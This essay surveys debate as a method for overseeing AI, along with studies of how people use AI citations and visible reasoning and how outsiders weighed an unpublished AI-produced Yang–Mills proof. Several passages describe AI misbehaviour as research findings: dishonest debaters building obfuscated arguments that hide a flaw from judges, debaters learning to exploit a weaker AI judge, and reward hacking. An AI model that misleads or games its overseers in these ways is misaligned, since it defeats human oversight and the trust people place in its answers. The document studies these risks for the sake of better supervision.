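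Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, though neither could find the flaw.

In their simplest recipe, Alice defends a false conclusion F using only logic. She chooses a claim A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then offers two steps: A is true, and if A is true, so is F. Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. She can split each step again with a new uncertain claim, and there will still be exactly one false claim in the argument. After five rounds of splitting she has 32 claims, and 31 are true. A judge who checks one at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

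Bob can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about any long argument, even a sound one. If the judge ignores this complaint, Alice can get away with a false conclusion, and if the judge treats it as decisive, no long argument can win. Checking all 32 claims would settle the matter, but debate was meant to make that unnecessary.

### Betting on the steps

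In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, the prover, argues for an answer. The critic, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the prover's claims instead of picking one to attack.

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high, or that it is too low.
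4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

Unlike Bob, the estimator can now give the claim about each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of being true and add that exactly one claim is false. This rules out the prover's conclusion without identifying the bad range. To profit, the prover has to find a range where 90 per cent is wrong in a direction it can predict. If it picks a range blindly and bets that the figure is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

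Suppose instead that the argument is sound, so all ten claims are true and the prover knows it. An estimator that still gives each one a 90 per cent chance of being true loses 0.1 whichever claim the prover picks, so it is penalised for raising a false alarm. But the penalty shrinks as the number of claims grows. If the conclusion depends on a thousand claims, the estimator can pretend that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9 per cent chance. It then treats the conclusion as certainly false, yet each figure is wrong by only 0.001.

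Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most some amount can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times that amount. In their example, the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all of its thousand steps, ρ is 1,000. The rules also multiply the stakes by ρ in each round, so an honest prover can later win back what a lying estimator took from it.

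If the prover knows whether each claim in a stable argument is true, its average reward is above a certain level whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's reward low, even when neither of them can find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly if training teaches it the strategy that earns the most reward against the estimator's best replies.

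This result requires the person who judges the last small claim to be right about it, and the guarantee applies on average over many questions, not to each one. In their formula, the estimator's work grows eightfold with every extra claim in a split, so the prover can use only a few claims at a time. A true conclusion loses if it has only unstable arguments. They defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the judge can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the current version, from July 2026, corrects with a new definition of stability.

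In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the choice of step back to the critic but make the critic's task simpler. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Suppose a conclusion needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and the prover claims that 66 support it. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Ten random checks would miss all the false claims at most about 4 per cent of the time. If the prover claims only 50 papers, one false claim overturns the majority and ten checks may well miss it, but the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

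Their guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure that asks people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them can do much better on the same argument. If an argument needs all its steps, this means roughly as many checks as there are steps. So a critic that doesn't know where the error is can save the judge a lot of work on an argument from many separate pieces of evidence, but almost none on a long chain. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reports a more favorable result for the judge, who needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript to decide correctly, provided the debaters can do their share of the work.

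### Judges who saw only the quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with a judge who could check only some of what the debaters said. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story of around 28,000 characters, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word, but everything else was the debater's own account.

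They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Most of the 19 participants were experienced student debaters at New York University, and some sessions used GPT-4 as the debater or adviser instead.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judges who chose the right answer | New characters quoted per round |
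|---|---|---|---|
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 402 |
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 362 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 169 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 127 |

By design, the adviser was right exactly half the time, so its conclusion alone gave judges no information. Judges who heard its argument and saw genuine quotations still did much better than guessing. A partly checkable argument was therefore far better here than bare testimony. Adding a human opponent improved results by another ten points, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 25.

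Quotations alone didn't protect judges from being misled. Human advisers quoted more in each round than debaters did, but when they argued for the wrong answer, they still deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Their quotations were all accurate, but they misled judges through what they chose to quote and how they explained it. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can supply that evidence, but in 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence.

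GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). That may explain why adding a rival GPT-4 didn't help them. Current systems are much more persuasive, so this result is mostly of historical interest.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) gave language-model debaters passages that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, with weaker language models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate's advantage over a single adviser shrank, and judges didn't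 consistently do better than when they answered alone. Part of the gain in the earlier experiments therefore seems to have come from debaters finding the relevant passage for a judge who couldn't look it up.

The comparison with a single adviser also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. But the advisers in these consultancies argued for the wrong answer half the time, while an ordinary assistant is usually trying to be right.

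### Judges with opinions and judges that don't check

People often already have a view on a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Both groups were more accurate after debates. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, a single adviser raised confidence in that answer about twice as much as a debate.

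Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic passenger flight. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side and no private source text. Judges chose the correct statement of two 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When several judges pooled their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

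This shows that a rival can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6 per cent isn't far above chance. Accuracy was much higher when Michael and colleagues' judges had verified quotations, though the questions and debaters differed too much to tell how much of the gap the quotations explain. The rise Carro and colleagues found on related questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, is too uncertain by their own statistical test to support their view that the benefit carries over.

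In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model that saw the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

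In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection itself. For example, it might run through the input on which the critic said a program would fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. In one of these pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the reviewed verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critic's claims as testimony.

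The experiment can't show which fault matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two faults always appeared together. It still suggests that a listener who asks a second AI for criticism will have no better idea which system to believe if she only notes that they disagree. The critic helps her when it gives her something to examine.

The critic's opening message produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. For problems like these, a listener could get most of the benefit by asking an independent system for one critique.

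### What does the judge's belief rest on?

Suppose the critic had raised three objections to the advice about C, and the patient had looked into each and found that it failed. She would have her own reasons for accepting the claims the critic disputed. She would accept the steps it did not dispute only because an opponent looking for mistakes had found none in them.

The better the critic is at exposing errors, the more reason the listener has to believe an argument that survives the debate. Suppose that 20 per cent of the adviser's arguments contain a serious error, and that the critic exposes 80 per cent of these and never convinces the listener that a sound argument is wrong. An argument that survives then has about a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error. If the critic exposes only 20 per cent of the errors, the chance is about 17 per cent. The listener may not be able to tell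 from the debate which of these critics she has.

The listener relies on the critic much as people in a house rely on a smoke alarm, whose silence gives them a reason to think there is no fire. This differs from testimony because the critic hasn't asserted that the unchallenged steps are true, and she doesn't have to believe anything it says. It also resembles Goldman's indirect justification, in which a novice judges experts by how they argue, but she has the advantage of being able to follow at least one dispute down to a fact she can check. If she later learns that the critic was a sham and would have approved anything, she loses her grounds for the unchallenged steps but keeps her grounds for the ones she looked into. Her belief therefore rests partly on reasons and partly on trust in a procedure.

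The trust can fail if the critic can't find errors. Debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, and Irving and colleagues suggest ensuring this by using the same model for both. But a copy of the adviser is likely to share its blind spots. If both have learned the same false claim about C, neither will question it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, when critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers instead of inventing faults in right ones, so an objection is better evidence than silence. The listener can also test an objection, regardless of who raised it.

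The critic must also be disposed to find errors, or at least have training that rewards it for exposing them. In Irving and colleagues' design, one side's gain is the other's loss. They warn that two systems both rewarded for seeming honest could settle on the same consistent falsehood. A critic can also win over the judge without exposing errors. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training by debate makes models less inclined to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. But they also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. A patient using two commercial assistants knows little about how either company trained its system.

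According to Irving and colleagues, the full reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, and a debate follows only one path through it. The judge understands that path and infers that the other branches would have turned out the same way. A short debate therefore gives the judge only a partial understanding. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes for more, that for every answer people rely on, a human will end up having "fully understood why that answer is correct", without deferring much to the model.

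Many users won't see a debate. Irving and colleagues expected developers to use debate in training, after which the system could simply give its answer. If the training worked, that answer comes from a more reliable source, but the user has no more reasons of her own than the hiker's companion had when he asked the innkeeper.

A user who sets up her own critic can at least test it by planting errors. She could change her kidney result in the adviser's argument from 41 to 61, or swap B for a medicine with a similar name, and see whether the critic objects. If it misses these errors, she shouldn't put much weight on its failure to object to the rest of the argument. If it catches them, she learns less, because she can plant only the kinds of error she would recognise, and the critic may be worse at finding other kinds.

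## What do people do with AI arguments they can partly check?

Researchers have begun to study what people do when an AI system gives them an answer along with links, an explanation or a display of its reasoning. They have measured whether people look at this material, whether its presence makes people more willing to accept an answer even when they don't look at it, and whether people behave differently when checking is easier.

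### How often people check

Most people say they check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. About 95 per cent said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, while 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. Common methods included searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

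*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports how often users of several chatbots hovered over references or clicked on them. Both rates were under 25 per cent for every chatbot. ChatGPT's users had the highest rates, hovering about 22 per cent of the time and clicking about 12 per cent. Users were still highly satisfied, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

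In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each put ten questions to GPT-4 through a website. Some saw answers with one or five numbered citations, and others saw answers with none. Participants could hover over a number to see a web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10 per cent, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did it at least once. Ding and colleagues call this checking, but a reader learns little more from an address than that a page exists.

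People check more when checking is their task. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people half an hour to check an article about the film industry against data on 1,724 films. The article contained six planted claims, of which three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled with the data. A panel beside the article offered an automatic AI verdict, an AI chat, the data table and a charting tool. Participants used the charting tool on 67 per cent of the claims they looked into, and on 55 occasions they used it after the automatic verdict had appeared.

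Even these readers, who mostly had technical backgrounds, sometimes stopped at weak evidence. Ten settled a claim when several tools agreed, and one was "mostly sure" when the two AI tools agreed. Both AI tools used language models to read the same data, so they could easily have made the same mistake. Seven of the 22 readers never judged a claim misleading. They may have checked other claims or missed the planted ones. Average confidence in the verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. The study had no comparison group and its participants were following instructions to check, so it shows how people check but not how often they would do so unprompted.

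### Links that nobody opens

People seldom open citations, but the citations might still affect belief just by being there. Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, they estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points. This is a small effect, about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied).

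For some participants, the site replaced the relevant addresses with ones from other people's questions. Answers with these random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, which implies a score about 0.13 above answers with no citation. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations people had hovered over. Those answers scored 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citation, and the difference could easily be chance. The experiment gives fair evidence that relevant citations raise trust a little, but very little evidence about random ones.

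Participants who hovered over a random citation saw an address unrelated to their question, but they trusted the chatbot's next three answers about as much as before. They don't seem to have taken the irrelevant citation as a sign of other faults, although few people hovered, so a modest drop in trust might not have shown up.

GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and the site then searched Google for pages that matched it. A reader who opened a relevant citation might have found support for the answer, but she would have been wrong to think that the answer came from that page.

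A much larger experiment gives clearer evidence about bad references. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI summaries to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines. Reference links raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, by the same amount whether the links were accurate or were broken, invalid or invented. The increase was greater among people with less education.

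People can't tell a real link from an invented one without opening it, so the equal effect is expected if hardly anyone looked. Trusting an unopened link may still be reasonable. If a system that invents its sources would usually be found out, the presence of a link is some evidence that the system is careful, though few people are likely to check an answer that a chatbot writes for a single user.

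Warren and colleagues' other results seem to conflict with both studies. In an experiment, 5,151 Americans each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The screenshots had source icons under the answer, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. Ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ reliably between these versions. Differences in trust were small and vanished once participants learnt whether the answer was right.

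The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Only about 500 people saw source icons alone, and about 500 saw no indicator. After correcting for comparisons among six versions, a study with groups that size would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Ding and colleagues found. The tasks also differed. People in Ding and colleagues' experiment asked about things they wanted to know and could at least see an address. People in the icon study saw screenshots with no links to open, and a row of icons may not have looked like evidence for any particular sentence.

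Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users suggest why a link might persuade people who don't open it. One said a link made it seem as if the system had "actually" gone and done research. Another took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so she didn't need to. Both were relying on what Goldman calls indirect justification, which works only if careless systems are less likely than careful ones to provide such links or labels.

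### Arguments on display

People can ignore a link by not clicking it, but when an answer includes its own reasoning, the steps are already in front of them.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, come closest to comparing a partly checkable argument with a bare conclusion. In their study, 752 participants acted as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants predicted whether the firm had hired the person, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents if it was correct. One group saw only the recommendation, another saw it with short reasoning, and a third saw it with longer reasoning.

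For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same information, which was a score for education, a score for experience and ten past hiring decisions. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other scores in the formula that determined the right answers. The experimenters told participants that the AI didn't have this score. Unlike the patient with the old stomach ulcer, these participants knew that what the argument left out was important.

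| | Recommendation alone | With short reasoning | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in all three groups used the extra score, since they agreed with the AI less often once they had it. But those who saw reasoning kept the AI's answer more often. The difference was four percentage points, or less than one decision per person over 20 candidates. Part of the difference in the last row may also come from the starting point, since people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates. The effect is modest, but it matters because the reasoning made participants less willing to act on the missing score even though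 it contained no information about that score.

The length of the reasoning made no reliable difference, though Chen and colleagues had expected from older research on persuasion that a longer argument would convince people more. They can't say whether participants followed the steps and found them sound or merely noticed that there were some, since either would raise agreement. Even sound steps about education and experience are a poor reason to ignore personality fit.

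Readers also miss errors they could find without outside information. One question in Warren and colleagues' screenshots was how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a 4-newton force without friction. The right answer divides 4 by 2, while the wrong one multiplies them to get 8, using the false formula that acceleration equals mass times force. Anybody who remembers school physics could catch the mistake, and participants had to spend at least half a minute on the screen. Across the three topics, people rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and right ones 3.78.

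The experimenters labeled answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right, and these labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Among people who saw a label, answers marked high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low-confidence scored 3.62. In the same group, right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested an effect of this kind on arguments that people can assess without outside knowledge. They gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Four groups read the same comments labelled as coming from a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. A fifth group saw no label.

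Participants rated the sound comments at about 3.8 out of 5 whatever the label. They rated the fallacious ones 2.40 on average without a label, 2.53 when labelled as an AI's work and 2.59 when labelled as an AI's work with human help. The average was 3.35 when the label named a human author and 3.37 when it named a human with AI help. The human labels thus removed about two-thirds of the gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments. Participants who believed that a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they looked less closely.

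People were about as critical of arguments with an AI label as of those with no label, which is fairly reassuring about arguments that openly come from an AI. AI arguments that reach people through somebody they trust are more of a danger. If a relative forwards the assistant's advice about medicines A, B and C as her own, the patient may read the same eight steps less critically.

### Making the check cheaper

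In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people accept wrong AI answers partly because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In their maze-solving experiments, explanations reduced this overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easier. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations seldom help people outperform an AI, and do so only when they let people verify its answer. Both proposals imply that making the evidence easier to reach should help more than adding explanation of it.

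Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and eight factual claims taken from fact-checking websites. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. The two documents it had relied on were one click away on the same screen. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong by design.

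In this study, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

The experimenters also varied what people saw with the verdict. One group saw only the percentage, another also read why the AI had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was more or less certain. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who saw one. Many people therefore used the explanation in place of the check it was meant to support, and so took the system's word for what the documents contained.

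That substitution did no measurable harm. People used wrong verdicts 36 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39 per cent with an explanation of the verdict and 32 per cent with one about uncertainty, and these differences could be due to chance. But the experiment had no group without access to the documents, so it can't show how much reading them helped. The AI's certainty also influenced people. They used 63 per cent of high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of low-certainty ones, although the experimenters had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right.

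Easy access to part of the evidence may discourage people from looking further. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people use an AI search tool to research and write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the American government should provide universal health care. One version of the tool hid its sources, and four others displayed them in different ways. When short summaries of the sources stayed visible beside or below the answer, people hovered over them 24 to 27 times on average, compared with 4 to 5 times when they had to do something to see the summaries. Some of that hovering must be accidental, because the mouse can easily cross a visible card. In every version, people opened fewer than one source on average. They clicked least, 0.32 times on average, when hovering brought up a preview.

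He and Liu also found that participants moved further towards agreeing with the claims under discussion when sources appeared in a sidebar than when the tool showed none. This would be the clearest case of unread sources changing people's beliefs about a subject rather than their ratings of an answer, but the result is fragile. The statistical model lets the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations, and the reported coefficient, 1.89, seems to describe an answer with no citations, for which the sidebar would be empty. The estimated effect shrinks as citations are added, though not reliably. The result is also one of several comparisons, and the other three ways of showing sources had no clear effect on agreement.

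The table sets these studies beside the ones in which people were free to ignore their sources or had been told to check.

| Study | Task | Where the evidence was | How much people looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Ask questions and rate trust in the answers | Addresses that appear on hovering | Hovered for 10% of answers |
| He and Liu | Research a topic and write a short essay | Summaries on screen, full pages behind links | Less than one click per person |
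| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | Decide whether to use an AI's verdict | Two documents on the same screen | 64% of people opened both every time |
| Nguyen-Truong and colleagues | Check an article's claims | Data and charting tool beside the article | Used the charting tool for 67% of claims |

Distance can't be the only reason for the differences, because the task also changes from row to row. The people who looked hardest at the evidence had to make a decision that depended on it. In a pilot of the fact-checking experiment, participants had to say whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Several read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the experimenters changed the question and added a time limit. Stakes probably matter too, but these experiments provide little evidence on that, since nobody's health or money depended on the answer. In Warren and colleagues' survey,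 39 per cent of people gave a high-stakes subject as a reason for checking.

Making a check easy isn't enough either. The hiring managers could compare every step of the AI's reasoning with a few numbers on the screen, and the readers of fallacies needed only the comment itself. An easy check helps when it tests the point that is wrong. Checking the AI's steps would not have shown the hiring managers the fault, because it was in what the steps left out.

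### Accepting an argument and having reasons for it

These results suggest that people often accept a partly checkable argument on trust. They rarely open links, but having links raises their trust somewhat. Seeing the AI's reasoning makes them slightly more likely to follow its recommendation, even when they have a better reason not to. But they don't always accept such arguments on trust. People who had a decision to make and documents on the screen mostly read the documents, and they accepted right verdicts much more often than wrong ones.

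It is harder to show that people who accept arguments this way feel they are judging the reasons. The best evidence comes from Nahar and colleagues, who asked people about the logic of each comment. Those who rated fallacies higher because of a human's name were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else. They presumably thought they were judging the reasoning. But the experimenters didn't ask them why they gave each rating, and equal confidence doesn't prove that they were unaware of the label's influence.

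None of this settles whether people were justified. Ding and colleagues measured trust in GPT-4's answers without reporting how many were right, so average trust of 8.1 out of 10 could be too high, too low or about right. In the hiring experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning made people follow it more in both halves. That helped them slightly while the AI knew as much as they did, and hurt them somewhat once they knew more than it did.

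Participants in the fact-checking experiment used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Since half the verdicts were wrong, about 67 per cent of those they used were right. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right nine times out of ten, about 95 per cent of the verdicts they used would have been right. They would have had much better grounds for trusting those verdicts without reading them any differently. They would also have sent about 30 per cent of the verdicts for further research, and nearly four in five of those would have been right.

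An experiment could better show what people base their beliefs on. Researchers could give some people only a conclusion and others the same conclusion with an argument they can partly check. They could then tell everyone that the source is worthless and measure how much confidence each group keeps.

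## What may a listener believe when no important step can be checked?

The people in those experiments had useful evidence available, even when they ignored it, but sometimes a listener has none. A company may announce a result and keep the proof secret. A specialist may publish every step in a form only other specialists can follow. And on some questions, such as whether a poem is good, no agreed test would show an outsider who is right.

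These situations differ in who could find a mistake. Nobody outside the company can find one in a proof it hasn't shown them. A few dozen people might be able to find one in a published proof, and everyone else could then hear about it. When there is no shared test, even two well-informed people may disagree about whether there was a mistake.

### A proof that outsiders couldn't read

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that physicists already trust the theory because its predictions match experiments very closely. Mathematicians want a proof that it is consistent without simplifying approximations. Such a proof would settle the first half of another of the Clay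 Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. OpenAI's result doesn't address the second half, the mass gap, which requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles.

OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the manuscripts. The company published its new results in mathematics and computer science straight away but left the release of the physics to the experts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Those experts were a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it, Hindustan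 Times reported.

An outsider therefore had OpenAI's word for both the conclusion and a check. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quotes the company's account that its models produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and that it finished translating the proof into Lean on 16 October. The outsider couldn't run the code, so the Lean check was just another statement from the same source. It was still worth a little, because a company about to give its code to five physicists has good reason not to lie about whether the code runs. But the physicists had the text and weren't yet convinced, and someone without the text could hardly claim better grounds than theirs.

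On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the code, about a million lines. They withheld the long text, which they did "not claim to fully understand". On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything else they had, marked as unassessed. They reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

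Someone who trusted OpenAI about the Lean check in October would have believed something true that didn't yet establish the conclusion. She might have asked whether the formal theorem was the same as the announced one, but nobody outside the committee and the company could have told her.

The committee cites this experience to defend the delay. It argues that a group entrusted with such material should hold it for a short, fixed period and release it with an account of what it establishes. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results had called for immediate publication. The committee compares the delay to the few days for which the arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, holds submissions for its moderators. A reader who commented on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) rejected the comparison and suggested that a true parallel would be moderators who posted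 extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers.

The objection seems right about this case. When an archive holds a submission, readers usually don't hear its claim in the meantime. But OpenAI had already announced its conclusion, so the hold kept back only what critics needed to examine it. The committee's reasons would support a delay much better if OpenAI had also delayed its announcement.

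### Records, motives and credentials

Publishing the text on 25 November changed little for most people because they can't follow it. They now depend on what they can learn about the people who can follow it.

A source's record can help a listener who understands nothing about its methods. If the eclipse in Goldman's example arrives on the predicted day, the people who see it gain some evidence that the astronomer who predicted it is reliable. They can use that evidence when she tells them something they will never be able to observe, such as the distance to a star.

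A listener learns more from a correct prediction when a guess was less likely to be right. A given town sees a total eclipse about once in 375 years on average, so someone who picked a date at random would be right about once in 137,000 attempts. One correct prediction is enough to rule out luck. But in a town where nine days in ten are dry, a man who says every morning that it won't rain has a 12 per cent chance of being right for 20 days running. A forecaster who is right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance, so 20 correct forecasts favour skill over always predicting dry weather by a factor of only about seven.

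A developer's test scores are also a track record, since the testers know the answers. The scores are a better guide to questions like those in the test than to a claim unlike anything the system has produced before. The public can check a predicted eclipse by looking, but no such observation will show them that Yang–Mills theory exists. The nearest thing to a record was OpenAI's earlier work. Lean had accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, and in October the company had withdrawn three manuscripts that had no Lean version. The new claim was more like the September one, provided that OpenAI's account of the Lean translation was true.

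A layperson can also ask how surprising a claim is to people who know the field. The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complication, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. A reader who knows this can start from the view that OpenAI claimed to have done a long, difficult job that experts had expected to be possible.

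Experts may also have reasons to give a false answer when they know the true one. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero discusses the problem of relying on experts whose interests may differ from the listener's. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source would assert it 95 per cent of the time if it were true. If the source would also assert it 10 per cent of the time if it were false, hearing it should raise her confidence to about 90 per cent. If the source profits from the claim and would assert it half the time if it were false, her confidence should rise only to about 66 per cent.

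A layperson can find out a source's interests more easily than they can check its physics. OpenAI plainly gains from a famous result. The physicists on the committee might gain too, because the company has said it won't seek academic credit and that each group will be credited for the explanations it writes. But they also reported a weakness in OpenAI's theorem and a failure to credit earlier work. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight, and these make it more likely that the committee would have reported a worse fault if it had found one.

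Courts face a harsher form of this difficulty because they must reach a verdict. Scott Brewer (1998), in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, doubts that judges and juries without scientific training can justifiably choose between scientific experts who contradict each other. They lack the training to evaluate the science well themselves, and looking for inconsistencies does not help if both experts are consistent. Judging witnesses by their demeanour favours good performers. Comparing credentials often fails because both sides can find highly qualified witnesses, and judging the worth of a qualification takes some knowledge of the field. Brewer concludes that whoever decides should have scientific training as well as legal authority.

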